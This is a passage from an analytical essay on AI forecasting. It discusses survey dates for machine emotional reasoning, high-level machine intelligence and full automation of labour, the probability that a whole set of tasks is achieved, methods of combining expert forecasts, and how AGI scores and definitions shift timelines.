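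For many uses this may not matter. Someone who wants to calm down before an interview may need only good advice. Some people think empathy is valuable partly because the other person feels something and has made an effort. If so, a machine's reply lacks something even if the recipient can't tell. That could explain why people often chose a human in Wenger's experiments, but so could a general distrust of algorithms.

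### Does written success count as arrival?

One argument that emotional reasoning has arrived is that psychologists have long accepted these tests as measures of human emotional intelligence, so rejecting them once machines do well looks like changing the standard after it has been met. Another is that McKinsey's standard was paid work, and some of that work, such as answering written complaints, doesn't require a face or a voice.

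The best counterargument is that a test of emotional understanding can work well for people without working well for machines. Psychologists use short written tests because they expect people who score well to also do better in real situations. That expectation comes from studying humans, who all learn about emotion by living among other people. A language model can pick the reply a textbook recommends without being able to detect, during a video call, that the other person has stopped listening.

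Schlegel and colleagues suggest that machines may have an advantage over long periods because they don't get tired or lose their temper. That is plausible, but ten attempts at a multiple-choice test don't establish it. Schlegel and colleagues also call for research on longer conversations, and Wenger and colleagues list voice, physical presence and repeated contact as open questions. Ovsyannikova and colleagues mention a study in which people benefited from a 25-minute conversation about their feelings whether they thought their partner was a human or an AI. This shows that people can benefit from a conversation even when they believe their partner is a machine, but it doesn't show that a machine is as good a partner as a human.

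The answer changes how McKinsey's dates look.

| Ability | McKinsey's date | On an easier standard | On a harder standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | about 2030 | Agreeing with human labels: possibly reached by 2018 | Telling what a particular person feels during a live conversation: open |
| Responding | about 2031 | Writing one good reply to a stranger: probably reached by 2025 | Supporting someone over weeks, by voice or in person: open |
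| Reasoning | about 2033 | Passing written tests: reached by January 2025 | Following one person's feelings as they change: open |

Schlegel and colleagues claim that software already recognises emotion as accurately as people do, and the 2018 date for sensing comes from an article they cite for this. If "accurately" means in agreement with labels, Barrett's objection applies fully to that claim.

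On the easier standards, McKinsey's dates were six to twelve years too late. That doesn't necessarily make them wrong, because they may be the latest dates in its ranges. On the harder standards, 2030 to 2033 is still in the future, so the dates can't be judged yet. The written results make an early date more believable, since a machine that can't reason about feelings has little chance of supporting anyone for long, but they don't show how many years the remaining steps will take.

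The harder standard suits a forecast about "emotional reasoning" in general, and the easier one suits a forecast about answering letters. A company that handles complaints by email doesn't need a machine that can read faces. But for a school that wants a machine to notice unhappy children, a score of 81% on a written test is weak evidence that the machine could do it.

Forecasters could make the harder standard testable by describing a task. They might ask when a system will hold ten weekly video calls with a client it has never met and match a support worker of median skill at judging the client's feelings and helping them. Clients could report their feelings after each call, and researchers could check how they were doing months later. The question would have to specify whether clients know they are talking to a machine, because that could change when a system meets the standard.

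## Why do the dates for single tasks not add up to one date for everything?

AI Impacts' 2023 survey produced two very different dates for when machines could do all human work. Researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. How the questions were worded probably explains much of the gap. But any date for "everything" also depends on whether progress on one task usually comes with progress on others, and on how the organisers combine the answers of people who disagree.

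### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

For both milestones, HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL), Grace and colleagues require unaided machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Both questions leave out adoption and any work, such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself.

In all three surveys, respondents put full automation of labor (FAOL) more than sixty years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The two should arrive together, or nearly so, because a machine that can do every task in a surgeon's day, including deciding what to do next, can do the surgeon's job. FAOL could even come first, since people do many tasks that belong to no occupation.

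| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The raw answers from 2023 are just as far apart. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed them in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published by AI Impacts. Among people who gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years, the median answers were a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years and a 10% chance of FAOL within 50 years.

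Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap. They put the two questions to different groups, so no respondent had to reconcile the answers. They also point out two differences in what came before the questions. One is that only the HLMI group was told to assume that science continues without major disruption. This may have made HLMI dates a little earlier, but it could explain the 69-year gap only if the FAOL group thought a collapse of science was quite likely.

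The other difference, which seems more important, is that the FAOL question comes at the end of a series in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Respondents first date four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then name an occupation that they think will be among the last to be automatable, and date that too. If they have just said that this occupation is eighty years away, they can't sensibly say that all jobs are forty years away. But respondents asked about "every task" may imagine a very capable machine without searching for the task that would be hardest for it.

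Another result from 2023 fits this explanation. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own research area had covered since they entered it. If someone had worked in computer vision for ten years and thought the field had covered 40% of the distance in that time, the rest would take another 15 years at the same speed. The median estimate calculated this way was 19 years for a single area. The direct forecast for every human task was only five years longer, at 24 years, while the forecast for every occupation was 93 years. The HLMI respondents don't seem to have added much time for the slowest areas.

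Their date also looks early compared with the survey's dates for single tasks. Researchers expected machines to prove publishable theorems in 2045, two years before the HLMI date, so machines would have to master anything harder in those two years. None of this proves that the order of the questions caused the gap. AI Impacts could test that by asking half of the HLMI group to name and date the last task before they answer the HLMI question.

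### The chance that all the tasks are done

McKinsey's rule that the slowest capability sets the date works if the dates are known. When they are uncertain, the date for everything can be later than the date for any single task, because any one of the tasks could be late and delay the whole.

Suppose that forecasters give n tasks the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ of being feasible by a certain year. If the tasks are independent, so that success at one gives no information about the others, the chance that machines can do all of them is

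P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If machines have a 90% chance of mastering each of ten tasks by a given date, and the tasks are independent, the chance that they master all ten by then is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. For thirty such tasks it is about 4%. A forecaster could therefore consistently rate each of the thirty tasks "very likely" and still believe that machines almost certainly won't be able to do all thirty.

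Independence is only one possibility. If the ten tasks always succeed or fail together, the chance of all ten is 90%. If nobody knows how the tasks are related, the most anyone can say is that P is no higher than the smallest of the probabilities and no lower than

1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)]

or zero, if that expression is negative. For the ten tasks this gives a range from 0% to 90%. The chance would be zero if, for example, the labs had enough money to solve exactly nine of the ten and were equally likely to leave out any of them. Each task would have a 90% chance of success, but one would always be missing.

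An even chance of completing all ten of ten independent tasks requires a probability of about 93% for each, since 0.93¹⁰ is close to 0.5. Thirty tasks require about 98% each, and the roughly 2,000 work activities on McKinsey's list would require 99.97% each.

The date for a whole set of tasks can change by a decade or more depending on how the tasks are related. For example, ten tasks might each have a 10% chance of being feasible by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2045, which gives each a median date of 2035. If they all become feasible at the same time, the median date for the whole set is also 2035. If they are independent, the chance that machines can do all ten is 0.1% by 2035 and only 35% by 2045. A list of median dates isn't enough to choose between these answers, because it doesn't show how the tasks are related.

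### Why tasks tend to arrive together

AI tasks are not independent. One better language model can make many of them achievable sooner, and a long shortage of chips would delay nearly all of them.

Another reason, given in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), is that most difficult tasks draw on several abilities, and many tasks share them. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI.) Understanding a film takes hearing, vision and working memory, so better working memory would help with films and many other tasks. The paper also cites research showing that many AI abilities closely track the amount of computing used in training.

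A common cause can make a big difference to the total. Suppose there is an 80% chance that someone finds a much better general learning method by 2040. With it, each of ten tasks has a 99% chance of being feasible by then, and without it each has a 54% chance. Any single task is still 90% likely, because 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.9. The chance of all ten is

0.8 × 0.99¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.54¹⁰ ≈ 72%

which is about twice the figure for independent tasks. For thirty tasks the chance is 59% instead of 4%.

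Past forecasting errors give some idea of how closely progress on different tasks is linked. The 2022 respondents' dates were too late for nine tasks and too early for none, as one would expect if a single advance had affected many tasks at once. But the 2016 respondents' dates were too late for text and coding and too early for robotics. Progress in writing therefore seems to be a good predictor of progress in programming but a poor one for robotic tasks such as laundry.

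The links may also weaken near the end of the list. After a general advance, AI quickly masters the tasks that depended on it, so the remaining tasks tend to be those that need something else, such as a sense of touch or a memory that lasts for months. Even if AI masters twenty tasks at about the same time, a forecaster shouldn't assume that it will master the last ten together.

### Tasks that nobody listed

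These calculations cover only the tasks on a list, but "every task" also includes tasks that nobody thought of or knew how to test, such as the emotional tasks missing from AI Impacts' list.

Adding a task to a list cannot raise the chance that machines can do everything on it, and may lower it. Suppose there is a 70% chance that machines can do all the listed tasks by 2040 and, if they can, a 50% chance that they can also do the unlisted ones. The chance that they can do everything by 2040 is then 35%. The 50% is harder to estimate, since forecasters usually leave tasks out because those tasks are difficult to describe or judge.

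Metaculus's definition of AGI includes robotics but leaves out pursuing a goal over a long period and having new scientific insights, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a charity that gives career advice. A system could therefore meet the definition without being able to do most remote jobs, or do those jobs and fail the definition because of the robotics. The Metaculus date may be too early for "everything" and too late for remote jobs.

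### Combining forecasters who disagree

Even if everyone agreed on the tasks, survey organisers would still have to turn many opinions into one date. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

Grace and colleagues average everyone's probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski takes the median. The following invented example, with three experts, shows the difference.

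| | By 2035 | By 2045 | By 2055 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| Ben | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Chloe | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Average | 24% | 48% | 66% |
| Median | 10% | 50% | 90% |

The even-odds date is about 2045 by either method, but averaging the answers makes the group look much less certain. Ana's answer raises the average in 2035, and Chloe's lowers it in 2055. The median is Ben's answer, and would stay the same if Chloe's answers were all zero. Adamczewski found the same pattern in the real data for tasks, occupations and "everything". The median started below the average and later rose above it, while the even-odds years for HLMI and FAOL were nearly the same by either method.

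An average of the years people name is even less useful because some answers are very late. Among respondents who named a year for an even chance of FAOL, the median wait was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000 years.

Some statisticians recommend averaging the odds instead, using a geometric mean, which multiplies the values and takes a root. This gives more weight to extreme opinions. If two people say 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%. If the first person changes their answer to 0.1%, the ordinary average falls only to about 5%, but the geometric mean falls to 1.0%. This is useful if the first person really means 0.1%, but a single answer of 0% makes the whole group's average 0%. Adamczewski couldn't use this method because so many respondents had curves at or near 0% or 100%.

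He also combined the HLMI and FAOL answers, giving the two questions equal weight.

| | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, averaged | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, averaged | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His recalculated median date for occupations is 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116. The 2843 date is so late because a sizeable minority gave FAOL almost no chance for centuries. If a quarter of respondents think something is practically impossible before 2800, the average can't go above about 75% until then, even if everyone else is certain. The median ignores how far away the latest answers are, so the combined 80% date is earlier than the 80% date for either question alone.

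Adamczewski defends the combined date by arguing that most readers will remember only one number. Of seven academic papers he found that quoted a date from the survey, six gave only the HLMI date, which is the earlier one, and one gave both. The sample is small, but the preference is clear. Still, the respondents evidently took the two questions to mean different things, and 2073 is a compromise that may match few of their views. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in combining the questions and very low confidence that the median is better than the average.

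He is rightly more confident about showing how much people disagree. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave chances from 1% to 60%. For FAOL in 2080 and 2100, the answers formed large clusters near 0% and 100%, so an average near 50% would match hardly anyone's answer.

### Three answers and a curve

The gamma curve that Grace and colleagues fitted to each person's three answers has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match two of the answers but usually not all three. In one bad case, the respondent gave a 10% chance of a wait longer than 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 0.02%.

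Part of the trouble was that the fitting treated a miss of five percentage points as equally serious everywhere, although moving from 94% to 99% is a much bigger change of opinion than moving from 50% to 55%. Adamczewski fitted curves that pass through all three points, and the combined results hardly changed. He developed these curves and sells access to them, so he had a reason to find a large effect, which makes the small one more believable.

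The way the organisers ask for the three answers matters far more. Respondents who were given years and asked for probabilities forecast twice as long a wait for HLMI as those who were given probabilities and asked for years. On the automation of retail salespeople, 85% of those asked for years expected an even chance by 2043 or earlier, yet half of those asked for the probability by 2043 put it at 50% or lower. The organisers had divided the respondents at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views.

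The answers already contain this effect, so no method of combining them can remove it. The combined date is therefore not a precise measurement of what researchers believe.

### One score for ten abilities

Another way to get a single date would be to combine the abilities into one score and see when it reaches 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues built such a score. They define AGI as matching the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. The list has ten abilities, each worth ten points.

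| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 is no longer a current model, so 57% doesn't describe today's systems, but the table still shows how a total can hide a lack of progress in one ability. The total rose by 30 points in about two and a half years, and at that rate it would reach 100% in early 2029. But the score for storing long-term memories stayed at zero, so the same straight-line projection never brings it to the full ten points. The total gives a date only because faster progress in mathematics and reasoning makes up for the lack of progress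 in memory.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% but a zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. They also describe how developers work around a weakness, for example by giving a model a very long text to read each time because it can't remember what it read yesterday. They think that people who mistake such workarounds for real ability will misjudge when AGI will arrive. The warning is fair for general ability, but a forecaster dating a single task should count a workaround if it gets the task done.

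Emotion has little effect on the total score. Theory of mind is worth two points, and GPT-5 got both. Recognising facial expressions is a small part of the four points for visual perception. A machine that was very bad at dealing with people could therefore come close to full marks. Physical skills don't count, so a machine could score 100% without being able to wire a house.

### Average, minimum or economic value

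*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which examines competing definitions of AGI, notes that the psychological theory fixes the list of abilities but leaves the weights and the method of combining them to whoever builds the score. Giving each ability ten points was therefore a choice, and Hendrycks and colleagues agree that other weights could be reasonable. GPT-5 would score 44% if memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, and 63% if memory storage counted for nothing.

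In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects to averaging altogether because it lets a strength make up for a weakness. He compares several ways of combining the same scores. The table applies four of them to GPT-5 and to a hypothetical version whose only improvement is a memory storage score of three out of ten, a change Fourati also tried.

| Method | GPT-5 | With some memory storage |
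|---|---|---|
| Average | 57% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 15% | 54% |
| Harmonic mean | about 0% | 49% |
| Minimum | 0% | 30% |

The geometric mean here is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. The harmonic mean averages their reciprocals and inverts the result, so low scores reduce it even more. Adding some memory raises the overall score only slightly if it is calculated as an average, but greatly under the other three methods.

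The average rises with every improvement, so it shows progress even while one ability is stuck. It also gives a rough idea of how broad a system's abilities are. But a high average can hide the lack of an ability that a job requires. A care worker who is excellent at nine things but can't remember the residents from one day to the next would soon lose the job.

The minimum is the right measure for work that needs every ability, for the same reason that McKinsey takes the latest date. It also doesn't depend on weights, but it depends heavily on how the list is divided. If Hendrycks and colleagues had treated storing and retrieving memories as one ability, GPT-5 would have scored 20% on it, raising the minimum from zero to 20%. Dividing the list more finely can lower scores. GPT-5 scored zero on sense of rhythm, which is part of hearing, so taking the minimum of all the smaller skills would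 give it zero for hearing, however well it transcribed speech.

Requiring machines to meet a strict minimum in every ability also holds them to a higher standard than we apply to people. If ten human abilities were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be at or above the median in all of them. The real proportion is higher, because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but most people would still fall below the median in at least one.

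The geometric mean is a compromise, but a single zero makes the whole result zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth of full marks. Using a hundredth of full marks would raise GPT-5's result from 15% to 39%. No test could tell a system with a millionth of human memory from one with none, so the 15% depends on an arbitrary choice. (Fourati gets 16% where the table has 15%, because he starts from a total of 58%.)

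Fourati's preferred measure averages the results over a range of methods, from the ordinary average to the harmonic mean, and gives GPT-5 a score of 24%. He supports it by noting that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores of about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning test. This is weak support, because the two percentages measure different things and a harder or easier reasoning test would have matched a different method.

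Economic weighting counts each task by the hours or wages that go into it. McKinsey's estimate that existing technology could do 57% of American work hours is an example, and is unrelated to GPT-5's 57%. Suppose a machine can do nine of a job's ten tasks, and those nine take up 95% of the hours. The average is 90%, the economic score is 95% and the minimum is zero. An employer deciding how many people to hire would want the economic score, while one hoping to run the department with no people would need the minimum.

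Economic weights also stop rare tasks, such as tuning church organs, from holding up a forecast. But they give unpaid work no weight, which leaves out most of the comforting that people do for one another. A high economic score also doesn't guarantee economic effects. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* discusses GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic tasks from American jobs. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon after its release, but AI's effects on the economy remained muted. The tasks may have lacked something that real jobs require, or companies may have been slow to adopt AI.

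OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" is a much weaker requirement than "every", and it is vague enough that people can disagree about whether AGI already exists. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, reports that the policy writer Dean Ball thought Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 basically met this definition, and that Cotra and others disagreed.

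### How a definition can double the wait

The Forecasting Research Institute combined these approaches in its survey of April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The system must therefore qualify in every occupation, but it can fall short on up to 10% of the tasks in each. The experts' median date was 2050, close to the 2047 for HLMI. The similarity is largely a coincidence, because the Institute's definition requires more skill but allows higher costs and leaves out physical work.

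The 2050 date also assumes that most of the Institute's panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The Institute asked how likely that was, and the median answer was 80%. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. Under the same assumption, experts put the 75% point at 2065, so a straight line between the two dates puts the overall chance at 50% in about 2057, seven years later than 2050.

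Definitions matter even more, relative to the wait, when the milestone is close. In another article, Planned Obsolescence claims that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can "easily double or triple" the median forecast. This is one forecaster's judgement, and nobody has measured it in a survey, but the article's own estimates show how it could happen. It describes three stages in the automation of AI research:

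- **Adequacy:** AI systems could keep making some progress if all the human researchers left.
- **Parity:** Losing the AI systems would slow research more than losing the people.
- **Supremacy:** Research would go faster without the people, who would only get in the way, as they now do in chess.

The article forecasts adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. Someone who calls all three "automated AI research" could therefore say it is two, four or five years away without changing their mind about the technology.

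Even adequacy is a demanding standard, because it requires AI systems to handle every essential task. Modern farm machinery does most of the physical work of growing food, but if every farmer disappeared, the harvest would fall to nothing. Similarly, AI systems could do nearly all the tasks in a research lab and still get stuck within weeks on the few they can't do. It would also be hard to tell when they had reached adequacy, since no company would hand its research over to machines that could only just keep it going.
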